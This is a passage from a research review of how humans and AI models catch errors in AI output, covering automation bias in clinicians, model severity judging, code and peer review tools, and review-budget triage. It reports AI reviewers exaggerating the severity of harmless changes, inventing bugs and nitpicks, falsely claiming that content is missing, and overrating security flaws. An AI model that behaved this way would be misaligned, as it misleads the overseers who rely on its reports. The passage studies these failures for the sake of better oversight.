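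In the same experiment, half the workers learned that the most accurate 10% would receive a £0.75 bonus, but this half did no better than the other. An average worker could expect to gain only 7.5 pence, so the result is weak evidence about stronger incentives. It's also possible that the workers were already trying hard and didn't understand the most difficult tables.

Time pressure had a less obvious effect in an experiment with pathologists. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with the help of an AI system's estimates. Each time, they had a time limit for half of the images.

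The AI improved the pathologists' performance overall. But in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. The study uses this as its measure of automation bias. Dratsch's experiment used a broader measure, counting every wrong rating that followed a wrong suggestion, including any that the radiologist would have got wrong anyway. So we can't conclude from the two figures that pathologists are more resistant to automation bias than radiologists.

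The time limit didn't make these switches more frequent, but it made the resulting answers worse. Suppose an image contains 30% tumour cells, the expert says 30% when working alone, and the AI says 60%. The expert might move to 40% with plenty of time, but to 50% in a hurry. Each counts as one switch from right to wrong, but the second answer is twice as far from the truth.

Researchers describe such movement with a measure called the weight of advice:

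weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the advice, and 1 means the expert adopted it completely. In the example, the weight is 10/30, or about 0.33, for the unhurried expert and 20/30, or about 0.67, for the hurried one. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the experts' final answers almost as much as their own first estimates did, and that time pressure increased the AI's influence.

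A hospital that just counted errors would have seen no effect from the time limit. But distance from the true percentage is only a proxy for severity. A 5-point error that moves one patient across a treatment threshold might matter more than a 20-point error that doesn't change another patient's treatment.

### Do reviewers catch severe errors more often than minor ones?

There is some reason to expect reviewers to catch the errors that matter. An experienced physician knows that mistakes about doses and allergies are dangerous and may read those lines more slowly. But this helps only if the physician recognises which kinds of lines matter. Physicians can't respond to the severity of a particular error until they notice that something is wrong. For example, a physician who wrongly accepts "once daily" has no reason to think about the blood clots it could cause.

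Biro's results show no sign that physicians caught severe errors more often than minor ones. Each of the 20 physicians reviewed four flawed drafts, and they missed the error in about 53 of the 80 reviews. At least 13 physicians missed each error, which accounts for 52 of those misses, so they must have missed all four errors at similar rates. Only five physicians caught the child's diabetic emergency, no more than caught a misspelt medicine.

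However, the sample is too small to rule out a real difference. If five out of 20 physicians catch an error, the true rate among similar physicians could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. If seven do, the range is 15% to 59%. The errors also differed in form, since the misspelling was visible on the page and the error in the reply about the child was an omission. The severity of the omission might have helped physicians notice it, but the difficulty of spotting something missing might have cancelled that effect.

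In the Nottingham experiment, readers often dismissed the AI's false markings but were badly misled when it failed to mark a cancer, even though a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary follow-up test. Visibility probably explains this better than severity does, because a false marking gives readers something to examine.

Translation research, by contrast, suggests that people notice major errors more reliably than minor ones. Almaghout and colleagues found that annotators agreed more often about major errors. But the scale those annotators used can make this partly true by definition. Under the guidelines from Freitag and colleagues, an error can count as major because it appears in a visible part of the text. Major errors may also be easier to see because they change more of the sentence.

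None of these experiments varies the severity of an error while keeping its form constant. Beck and colleagues came close to keeping the form constant, since every wrong statement followed the same pattern, but they didn't grade how much each error mattered. A direct test could add a zero to the dose of a dangerous drug in one draft and to the dose of a harmless vitamin in another, in the same position and surrounding text. If reviewers caught the drug error more often, it would be because they knew it was more serious. Until someone has shown that reviewers do this, a hospital shouldn't assume that its physicians will miss only the errors that don't matter.

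### Experts and artificial conditions

Much of this evidence comes from non-experts, and experts working in their own field might do much better. The crowdworkers who judged confident answers had little reason to know the subject, and most of the people who checked emissions figures had probably never read a table of them before.

The evidence on whether experience helps is mixed. In Dratsch's experiment, when the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right about twice as often as the others. They were also much less likely to follow the system when it wrongly suggested a more worrying category. The pathologists with more professional experience tended to rely less on the AI, as did those with more confidence in their own unaided estimates. But only five of the radiologists were very experienced, and in both studies experience reduced the problem without eliminating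 it.

Povyakalo and colleagues found a different pattern with computer-aided detection, older software that marks suspicious areas on scans. It raised the share of cancers found by the least discerning readers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered the share found by the six most discerning by 14.5 points (cited in Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*). An average across all readers would have hidden this difference. A likely reason for the drop is that the best readers had been finding cancers that the software missed, so they had the most to lose from following it.

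*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025), a broader review, found the same disagreement. Some studies report automation bias among experts, while others report little or none with a similar arrangement, in which the AI makes one recommendation and the expert accepts or rejects it. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute such contradictions partly to poorly described tasks and too little testing with the systems' intended users.

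Attitude may matter as well as expertise. In the emissions experiment, people who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors than enthusiasts. They also raised more false alarms, but were more accurate overall. The researchers measured these attitudes but didn't change them, so the result doesn't show that making someone more sceptical would make them a better reviewer.

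Simulations may also make people look better or worse at catching errors than they are. The physicians in Biro's study had no real patients to protect and no medical records built up over years of appointments, which might have made them less careful. But they also knew that researchers would examine their replies, and they had no other patients waiting, which might have made them more careful. The simulated drafts contained far more errors than a good system would produce, which probably made the errors easier to catch.

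Experiments that concentrate on wrong AI output also give little evidence about whether people do better with AI or without it. A radiologist who follows bad advice on 12 mammograms may benefit from good advice on hundreds of others. The pathologists did better overall with the AI than without it. But the benefit and the harm can fall on different patients. If the AI helps mostly with routine cases and misleads people on a few dangerous ones, average accuracy could rise while the number of serious misses stays the same or increases.

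## Can software tell serious errors from harmless ones?

A hospital that can't rely on its physicians to notice the one dangerous line in a draft might have a program read the draft first. The program would have to find where the draft differs from the patient's record and judge which of those differences could hurt the patient.

A simple text comparison could find many of the differences in the invented discharge summary, but it wouldn't distinguish the wrong anticoagulant dose from the misspelt clinic name or a harmless synonym.

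A fair test of whether a program can tell serious errors from harmless differences needs to include both. If the test contained only serious errors, a program that called every difference serious would get a perfect score without being able to tell them apart.

### Chest X-ray reports with harmless changes

In *Beyond Scalar Scores*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) used the ReEvalMed benchmark, which has 400 pairs of chest X-ray reports. Each pair consists of a correct report and a changed version. In 200 pairs, the change could affect diagnosis or treatment, for example by describing a benign growth as malignant. In the other 200, the change is clinically harmless, such as a synonym or a negligible difference in a measurement.

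A program gets two accuracy scores. Discrimination is the share of serious pairs that it calls serious, and robustness is the share of harmless pairs that it calls harmless. A program that called every pair serious would score 100% on discrimination and 0% on robustness, and one that guessed by coin toss would score about 50% on each.

The researchers first tested programs that rate the similarity of two reports with a single number. A report counted as seriously wrong if its rating fell below a cut-off, which they chose for each program to make the lower of its scores on the two halves as high as possible. BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, scored 19% on both halves. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare words by meaning, scored 24% on both.

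These scores are worse than chance, so the programs ranked many of the pairs backwards, probably because a harmless rewording can change a whole sentence while a serious error may change only one word. Reversing every BERTScore verdict would have scored 76% on both halves, but this would be useless in a hospital because it would also reject an exact copy of the correct report.

Lu and colleagues then gave language models both reports and asked them to label each difference as critical, significant or insignificant. The whole report counted as seriously wrong if any difference was labelled critical or significant. The table also includes a second method, in which the model listed the differences before rating them.

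| Model | Discrimination, one step | Robustness, one step | Discrimination, two steps | Robustness, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 42.5% | 95.0% | 69.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84.0% | 98.0% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0% | 57.5% | 65.0% | 79.5% |

In one step, GPT-5.1 missed only 3 of the 200 serious errors, but it also called 115 of the 200 harmless changes serious. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed 17 serious errors and called 32 harmless changes serious. Most of the other models resembled GPT-5.1. One medical model, Hulu-Med-32B, caught every serious error but accepted only 23% of the harmless changes.

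The rule for combining labels may make this worse in longer reports. If a report has five harmless differences and the model wrongly labels each one significant 15% of the time, it will flag the report 56% of the time.

False alarms would also matter more in practice than in this test, where half the pairs contained a serious error. Suppose 10 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error and the rest contain only harmless changes. At GPT-5.1's one-step rates, the program would catch nearly all ten errors and raise about 570 false alarms. With the costs from the earlier dose example, 1,000 for a miss and 20 for a false alarm, the total would be about 11,500. Without the program, the ten misses would total 10,000. At Claude Sonnet 4.5's rates, the total would be about 4,000.

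### Judging in two steps

Separating the two jobs had mixed results. In the two-step method, the model first listed every difference, and a second request asked it to rate each one in a single word, using criteria for that type of difference. GPT-5.1 became better balanced, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to flag about half of the harmless changes, and Gemini 3 Pro missed about a third of the serious errors. LingShu-32B, another medical model, accepted 5.5% of the harmless changes, down from 64%.

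The measure d′ from signal detection theory shows how well a model separates serious errors from harmless ones, apart from its threshold for calling an error serious. A rough calculation from the table gives GPT-5.1 a d′ of 2.0 in one step and 2.2 in two, so most of the change came from a higher threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.5's threshold dropped, and its d′ fell from 2.4 to 2.1. Gemini 3 Pro's d′ fell from 1.7 to 1.2.

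Lu and colleagues didn't isolate the cause. One possibility is that a model asked only to list differences produces a longer list, which gives the second step more chances to rate a harmless difference as significant. The second step also can't rate a serious error that the first step left out. The relative strength of these effects could easily vary between models.

### Training on balanced examples

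Lu and colleagues also tried to teach small models to tell serious errors from harmless ones. They took 2,000 real reports and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write two altered versions of each, one with a serious error and one with a harmless change. A clinician checked 400 of the resulting 4,000 pairs and approved 93%.

The researchers first used these examples to teach the models the answer format, then trained them to prefer each correct severity label over its opposite. In one-step judging, MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, rose from 49% to 75.5% on discrimination and from 9% to 80% on robustness. Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose model, did better with two steps, reaching 78.5% on discrimination and 70.5% on robustness.

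This is a large improvement for models that are cheap to run, but the trained MedGemma still misses about a quarter of the serious errors. With the same invented costs, its total would be about 6,400 per 1,000 drafts, which is better than GPT-5.1 in one step and worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The results may also overstate how much the training helped, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training examples using descriptions of each error type that it had drawn from the test itself. The researchers did tell it not to reuse the test's examples.

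The developers have since replaced all three commercial models, so the percentages are out of date. A more lasting limitation is that every program had a correct report to compare with. A physician checking a new discharge summary has only the patient's record, which is longer and messier and may be wrong.

### Do models rank errors as people do?

People disagree about how severe individual errors are, but a program might still rank types of error as most people do. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with descriptions of photographs in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* They changed one Chinese character in each correct description to create an error in a person's age, gender, clothing colour or clothing type. For example, a man playing tennis in a yellow top became a woman, a boy, a man in a purple top, or a man in a yellow coat.

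The researchers asked 25 university students and four AI models to rate the quality of the descriptions from 0 to 100. The table shows estimated average ratings when the raters could see the photograph. A lower rating means a more severe error.

| Error | Students | GPT-4o | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 25 | 37 | 25 |
| Clothing colour | 33 | 48 | 29 |
| Age | 53 | 46 | 39 |
| Clothing type | 53 | 59 | 35 |

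The students treated a wrong colour as much worse than a wrong age, but GPT-4o rated the two about the same. Two DeepSeek models, which saw only text, also treated colour errors as mild. ByteDance's Doubao ranked the errors most like the students did, but many of the differences between its ratings were not statistically significant.

Sun and colleagues suggest that colour errors seem severe to people because the brain processes colour differently from other properties. They didn't test that explanation. Their experiment used only eight photographs, and the models it used are now old.

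In the text-only condition, DeepSeek-V3's ratings had the highest correlation with the students' ratings, at 0.78, even though it underrated colour errors. A program's ratings could likewise agree with physicians' ratings on most errors in discharge summaries but be too low every time an allergy is missing, and a single correlation might not reveal this.

The students' order may not be correct either. In an earlier experiment with similar errors, people rated colour errors as worse than gender errors. The students also weren't judging how much harm the errors would do in a particular use.

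### Criticisms of scientific papers

Peer review is a harder test, because the reviewer has no correct version of the paper to compare it with and must decide which faults are worth raising. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged first whether each criticism was correct, then how significant it was, and then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

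| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Average significance of correct criticisms (0–2) | Correct, significant and well evidenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer of each paper, but their correct criticisms mattered more. This may be partly because the instructions limited each AI review to five criticisms. Human reviews averaged about nine and could point out typos, so a human who sent only their five most important points might have scored higher too.

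About a quarter of the AI criticisms did not appear in any human review. The scientists judged 82% of these to be correct, though these criticisms were somewhat less likely to be highly significant than those that humans also raised.

Despite the high averages, the scientists' most common complaint was that the AI reviewers exaggerated the importance of some faults. Of 260 comments about AI weaknesses, 54 were about reviewers not knowing what is normal in a field, and 46 were about reviewers demanding too much or asking for work outside the paper's scope. In one case, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper didn't give enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the objection irrelevant, because research teams at CERN normally keep such material internal.

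Another 37 comments were false claims that something was missing. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a paper on air pollution for not correcting a known bias, although the paper describes the correction over several lines. Such claims take time to check because the author or editor has to search the whole paper to refute them. The count covers only AI reviewers, so it doesn't show how often human reviewers made the same mistakes.

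Kim and colleagues also tested whether newer models could judge the criticisms in place of the scientists. On 908 criticisms that two scientists had judged separately, the scientists agreed about correctness 85.8% of the time and about significance 59.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.9% for correctness and 56.7% for significance. The model therefore agreed with the experts about as often as they agreed with each other. Because the experts so often disagreed about significance, this kind of test can't show whether a program judges it better than they do.

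### Real bugs, invented bugs and nitpicks

OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise code written by ChatGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to hide subtle bugs in the code. Programmers then rated critiques on whether they caught the hidden bug, left out anything severe, or contained invented bugs or nitpicks. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* describes nitpicks as small, unhelpful complaints.

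CriticGPT caught many more of the seeded bugs than programmers paid to review the same code, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each task. It also produced many more invented bugs and nitpicks than they did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely both to catch the real bug and to include a false or trivial claim.

The researchers could adjust this balance. For each piece of code, they generated 28 possible critiques and chose the one with the highest value of:

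predicted quality + weight × number of passages criticised

A higher weight favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also raise more false alarms. The researchers said they didn't know which balance was best. Programmers who started from CriticGPT's critique and deleted the bad comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer made-up problems and nitpicks.

These results were for short pieces of code, and the deliberately inserted bugs were more severe on average than the ones ChatGPT produced by itself. OpenAI's later code reviewer works on whole software projects. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025) reports that OpenAI designed it to avoid false alarms, even if it missed some bugs, so that developers would keep trusting it. OpenAI's developers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. This suggests that many of the comments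 were worth reading, but it doesn't measure how many serious bugs the reviewer missed.

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, directly measured how many bugs AI reviewers miss. They collected 174 changes to open-source Python programs, each of which had introduced a bug that developers later fixed. The best reviewers found about a third of these bugs. When GPT-5.2 criticised and revised its own review, it found 45.8% of the high-severity bugs and 27.0% of the medium-severity ones. The figures for GPT-5-mini were similar, but two smaller models showed no clear difference between the two severity levels.

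The physicians in Biro's study were no more likely to catch serious errors than minor ones. GPT-5.2's higher catch rate for severe bugs doesn't prove that it distinguished serious bugs from harmless ones, because severe bugs may also be more conspicuous and an AI model assigned the severity labels. GPT-5.2 also missed more than half of the high-severity bugs.

A review tool can make mostly useful comments and still miss nearly all the bugs. In the same test, 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, counting suggestions about style, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known bugs. A team that judged it by reading its comments would greatly overrate it.

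### How developers respond to AI comments

Some tools sort their own comments. CodeRabbit, a commercial code reviewer, uses headings such as "Potential issue", "Refactor suggestion" and "Nitpick", which look like a severity scale. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) does not treat them as one. The headings describe the type of comment, so a "Potential issue" could be a bug in a feature that nobody uses.

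Whether developers act on a comment is another possible guide to its importance. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied 54,713 AI comments on open-source projects. Developers marked 72.9% of the comments from GitHub's Copilot as resolved, compared with 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for OpenAI's Codex. But 88.6% of Codex's resolved comments concerned code that didn't work properly, compared with only 18.1% of Copilot's. Many of Copilot's other resolved comments were about alternative ways of writing the code or about documentation, which a developer can often fix in a few seconds. The tool with the highest resolution rate was therefore not the one most focused on bugs.

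The researchers also read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. Developers called the comment low-value in only 11 of them. They more often replied that the code was intentional (112) or that the AI was wrong (67). But only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments received any reply, and developers may ignore trivial comments instead of arguing with them.

Missing background knowledge is a problem in code review, as it was in the particle physics review. In the developer survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 32% reported incorrect AI comments that arose because the tool lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. Some teams respond by adding developers' corrections to the tool's instructions.

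### Severity ratings for security flaws

AI systems that look for security flaws often give each one a severity rating, and the evidence conflicts on how accurate those ratings are. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super hacker, it's a sales pitch*, contractors working for Anthropic reviewed 198 of Claude Mythos's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in about 90%. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes a comparison of 27 flaws in which 14 of the model's ratings didn't match. Thirteen were too high and one was too low.

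The samples may have contained different kinds of flaws, and seeing the model's rating first may have influenced the contractors. Still, nearly all the mismatches in the smaller sample lean towards exaggeration, as the radiology results do.

A flaw's severity is hard to judge from the code because it depends on how people use the software and what access an attacker would already need, according to Help Net Security. For example, a flaw in a login page is much more dangerous on a public website than on a computer with no network connection. Anthropic's public dashboard of software flaws lets readers filter them by severity ratings from the model, an outside security firm, or the software's maintainers, who are the most likely to know how people use it.

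### Why confidence is not severity

Language models assign a probability to every word they write, so a simpler method might be to flag the words a model was least sure of. A common measure of this uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum covers every word the model might have written next, and p is the probability of each. Suppose a model drafting the invented discharge summary gives "slight" and "mild" a 50% chance each when describing a cough. For the anticoagulant, it gives "once daily" 98% and "twice daily" 2%, although the patient should take it twice daily. The entropy is 1 bit for the cough and about 0.14 bits for the dose, so the program would highlight a harmless choice between synonyms and miss the dangerous error.

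The wrong dose, "once daily", fits its context, so the model can assign it high confidence and a physician may overlook it.

A better measure could treat "slight" and "mild" as the same answer, which would remove that false alarm. But if the model were equally unsure about the date of the old ankle sprain and the anticoagulant dose, both would still get the same score. In the expected-loss rule, confidence can help estimate p, the probability of an error, but not L, the harm the error would do. If L is 1,000 for a wrong dose, even a 2% chance of that error amounts to 20 units of expected harm, while a 50% chance of the "wrong" synonym amounts to none.

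A model that checks someone else's draft can likewise flag, correctly and with full confidence, a difference between "high blood pressure" and "hypertension" that doesn't matter.

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) asked five models to rank passages in scientific papers by how likely they were to contain a major error, a task that combines likelihood and severity. The researchers used AI to create 713 test cases, each a paper with an inserted error that invalidated one of its main claims. Some papers were used twice, with different errors. GPT-5 did best, but its first three choices included the error in only 19.2% of cases, and its first ten in 39.1%.

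Newer models may rank passages better. A hospital could also have a program estimate how likely each item is to be wrong, and separately have its physicians decide in advance how much harm each type of error could do. The program's estimate for the dose would then count for much more than its estimate for the cough.

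## How can limited review time be sent to the riskiest outputs?

Ranking the passages in a draft helps a reviewer who has time to open it, but AI can produce more drafts than reviewers can open. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

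The number of changes grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Because the total also tripled, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The share covered by AI review tools rose from 19% to about 84%.

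Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before, so quality didn't suddenly collapse. But He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects. They advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and they describe how best to divide human attention as an open question.

### Recall and precision at a review budget

Suppose a hospital has 100 AI-drafted discharge summaries and time to check ten of them properly, a review budget of 10%. Five of the 100 contain a consequential error, but nobody knows which five. A program gives every summary a risk score, and the physicians read the ten with the highest scores.

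If those ten include three of the five bad summaries, the program's recall at this budget is 3/5, or 60%. Its precision is 3/10, or 30%, because three of the ten summaries the physicians read had a consequential error. Choosing ten summaries at random would average 10% recall and 5% precision.

The two measures are connected:

precision = recall × share of outputs with an error / review budget

In the example, precision is 0.60 × 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.30. Rare errors keep precision low even when the ranking is excellent. If one summary in 100 were bad and the program always ranked it in the top ten, reviewing those ten would give 100% recall, but nine of the ten would be fine.

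A small budget also limits recall. If 20 of the 100 summaries were bad, ten checks could catch at most half of them, so a recall figure is hard to interpret without the budget and the error rate.

Recall is the share of errors that reach a reviewer, who still has to notice them. The physicians in Biro's experiment caught only about a third of the planted errors. At that rate, reviewers using a program with 60% recall would correct about 20% of all errors.

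### Ranking translations by difficulty

In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, Metzger (2026) applied these measures to AI translations from Pali, the classical language of Theravada Buddhist scripture. Few people can check such translations, and many classical texts have no human translation. Much of the Pali canon does have one, so Metzger could calculate the risk scores without it and then use it to test them.

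Three capable but not top-ranked AI models each translated 15,493 passages, producing 46,479 translations. Metzger then gave every passage a novelty score, which was higher for passages with many rare words and letter sequences, few of the canon's stock phrases, and few similar passages elsewhere. A second score measured how much each translation differed in meaning from the other two translations of the same passage.

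Metzger tested the scores on 3,000 translations, made up of the 500 that looked riskiest on a preliminary score and 500 from each of five lower-risk bands. Three stronger models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) compared each translation with the Pali and the human translation, and labelled it valid, a minor error or a major error. Metzger used the majority label. A major error materially changed the meaning, for example by reversing a negative or leaving out essential content.

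After adjusting for the sample's higher share of risky translations, Metzger estimated that 2.9% of all translations had a major error and 9.3% had a minor one. The table shows what a reviewer would find by reading the riskiest 20% by each score.

| Ranking | Major errors found | Minor errors found | Precision for major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 20% | 20% | 2.9% |
| Difference from the other translations | 40.9% | 28.4% | 6.0% |
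| Novelty | 48.7% | 35.9% | 7.1% |
| 70% novelty, 30% difference | 60.6% | 31.3% | 8.9% |

The combined score caught major errors at almost twice the rate of minor ones, although it doesn't measure severity. Perhaps models tend to get the meaning of unfamiliar passages completely wrong, while small errors can occur anywhere. Even so, more than three-quarters of the translations in the riskiest 20% had no errors. The 60.6% recall for major errors is also slightly inflated, because Metzger chose the weights using the same sample. On passages not used to choose the weights, recall averaged 54.9%.

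Novelty shows that a passage is hard to translate, but the translation may still be correct. Similarly, a hospital could first review summaries for patients with many medicines and several specialists, though any one summary might have no errors.

### Scores from stronger models

To judge the translations themselves, Metzger used GEMBA, in which a language model reads the source and the translation and gives a score from 0 to 100. The same three stronger models scored all 3,000 translations, this time without seeing the human translation. The 10% with the lowest average scores contained 81.6% of the major errors, and the lowest 20% contained 94.7%.

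These figures aren't comparable with the 60.6% in the table, because the sample of 3,000 was chosen to include many risky translations. The combined novelty score found 47.3% of the major errors in that sample at a 10% budget, so the models' scores were still much better.

A bigger problem is that the same three models supplied both the scores and the labels. If they all misread a Pali construction in the same way, they could give a bad translation a high score and then label it valid, and the test would count that as a success. Seeing the human translation when they assigned the labels would have helped, but probably not in every case.

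Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, therefore labelled 500 of the translations personally and found major errors in 91. The 50 translations with the worst scores included 43 of them, a recall of 47.3%. Much of the drop from 81.6% was unavoidable, because 50 translations can include at most 50 of the 91, or 55%. The worst 100 included 67 of the 91, or 73.6%.

Metzger picked many of the 500 translations because they were difficult or because scores disagreed about them, so these percentages don't predict recall over the whole collection. They are also based on one person's judgment. But they show that the scores weren't just predicting the models' own labels.

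The models' labels were more reliable for major errors than for minor ones. Metzger judged 91 errors to be major, and the models had given 85 of them the same label. Metzger agreed about only 69 of the 170 translations that the models had labelled as having minor errors, and considered most of the others valid. Models similarly tend to exaggerate the severity of harmless changes in radiology reports.

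Scores from weaker models were less useful. When Metzger used scoring models of the same class as the translators, with none scoring its own work, recall at a 10% review budget fell from 81.6% to 61.4%. On the translations Metzger had labelled, it fell from 47.3% to 36.3%. A hospital that already uses the best available model to write its summaries would have no stronger model to score them.

Scoring every output also costs money. Metzger suggests using novelty to choose which translations to send to the stronger models, but didn't test the whole procedure. Combining novelty with the models' scores produced a worse ranking than the models' scores alone.

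### Fewer false alarms in radiology reports

With a ranked list, reviewers can stop when their time runs out. Some tools instead flag every output that seems to contain an error, so the number of flags determines the workload. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (2026) tested whether a tool could raise fewer flags without finding fewer errors.

The researchers compared three designs on 1,000 real reports from a hospital database. In the first, OpenAI's o3 model looked for errors and checked the ones it found in response to a single prompt. In the second, a much cheaper model first cut each report down to its findings and conclusions. The third added a separate step in which o3 re-examined each possible error in the context of the report. Physicians and radiologists then checked every flagged report.

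| Design | Reports for human review | Reports with a confirmed error | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 192 | 12 | 0.063 |
| Clean-up, then one prompt | 164 | 13 | 0.079 |
| Clean-up, detection, separate check | 88 | 14 | 0.159 |

The third design more than halved the number of reports sent for human review and found about as many errors. The difference between 12 and 14 errors is too small to mean anything. But even with this design, reviewers would see about five false alarms for every real error.

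Human time made up nearly all of the cost. The researchers valued a minute of a radiologist's time at $4.74. If each flagged report took one minute, review would cost about $910 per 1,000 reports with the first design and $417 with the third. The AI cost less than $10 in either case.

The real saving may be smaller, because the false alarms that remain could take longer to resolve. The clean-up step removed easy ones, such as an apparent conflict between dates in a report's header and main text. A radiologist has to think about the cases where the model flagged wording that was clinically equivalent to the model's alternative, which made up 16 of 30 false alarms sampled from the third design.

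The study shows less about errors in AI drafts. The reports came from an existing hospital database, and the researchers excluded any already marked as wrong. They didn't grade the errors by severity. Most importantly, people checked only the flagged reports, so nobody knows how many errors all three designs missed. The tool's precision would be the same whether it found 14 of 15 errors or 14 of 50.

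### One radiologist or two

A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening measured what reviewers missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on nearly 106,000 women whom the trial randomly assigned to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists normally read each scan. In the other, an AI system helped decide how closely radiologists read each scan.

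In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe a system that gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan scored 10. The system also flagged roughly the riskiest 1%, and radiologists were told to call those women back for more tests unless the flag was an obvious false alarm.

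In an interim analysis of about 40,000 women in the AI group, only 7% of scans scored 10, but they included 208 of the 244 cancers that screening found. One in 14 of these scans showed cancer, compared with about one in 1,000 of the rest. Most of the second radiologist's time therefore went to the group of scans that contained most of the cancers. These figures may make the score look slightly better than it is, because a second radiologist had an extra chance to find cancers in the high-scoring scans, and the total leaves out cancers that nobody found.

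The final results, including detection rates from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, were:

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

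The AI group also needed 44.2% fewer scan readings. The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%, which was its main aim.

This is good evidence that a risk score can save expert time without increasing the number of serious cases missed. But a hospital can't assume the same would happen with AI-written text. At least one radiologist read every scan, including those with the lowest scores. So the trial supports giving some outputs a lighter review, but not leaving them unread, as the software company did with a third of its code changes.

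The AI in the trial also hadn't produced the scans. When one language model scores a summary written by another, it may miss a wrong dose because it makes the same mistake. The trial also tested more than triage, because the system marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or higher. Some of the extra cancers may have been found because of those marks.

Finally, the researchers could count missed cancers because these often cause symptoms within two years, and the health system records the diagnosis. But a wrong dose in a discharge summary may harm a patient without anyone linking the harm to the summary.

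### When an AI system withholds its advice

When triage marks only some outputs, people may draw conclusions from a missing mark. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested what happens in a related situation, when an AI system gives advice on some questions and withholds it on others. They asked 259 clinicians how they would treat patients with acute respiratory failure, based on descriptions of real cases.

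The patients could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these, or none. Each condition had its own treatment, so clinicians made three decisions per patient. They treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six, 125 clinicians saw the AI's prediction for every condition. The other 134 saw only some of the predictions and, in place of the rest, a message that the model "defers to you".

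A real system would have to guess which of its predictions were wrong. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction. They also withheld a few correct ones, about 11% of the total withheld, to make the system less perfect. The table covers the decisions for which the system had a prediction to withhold.

| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
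|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's prediction, usually wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI had withheld its prediction | 55% | 42% | 41% |

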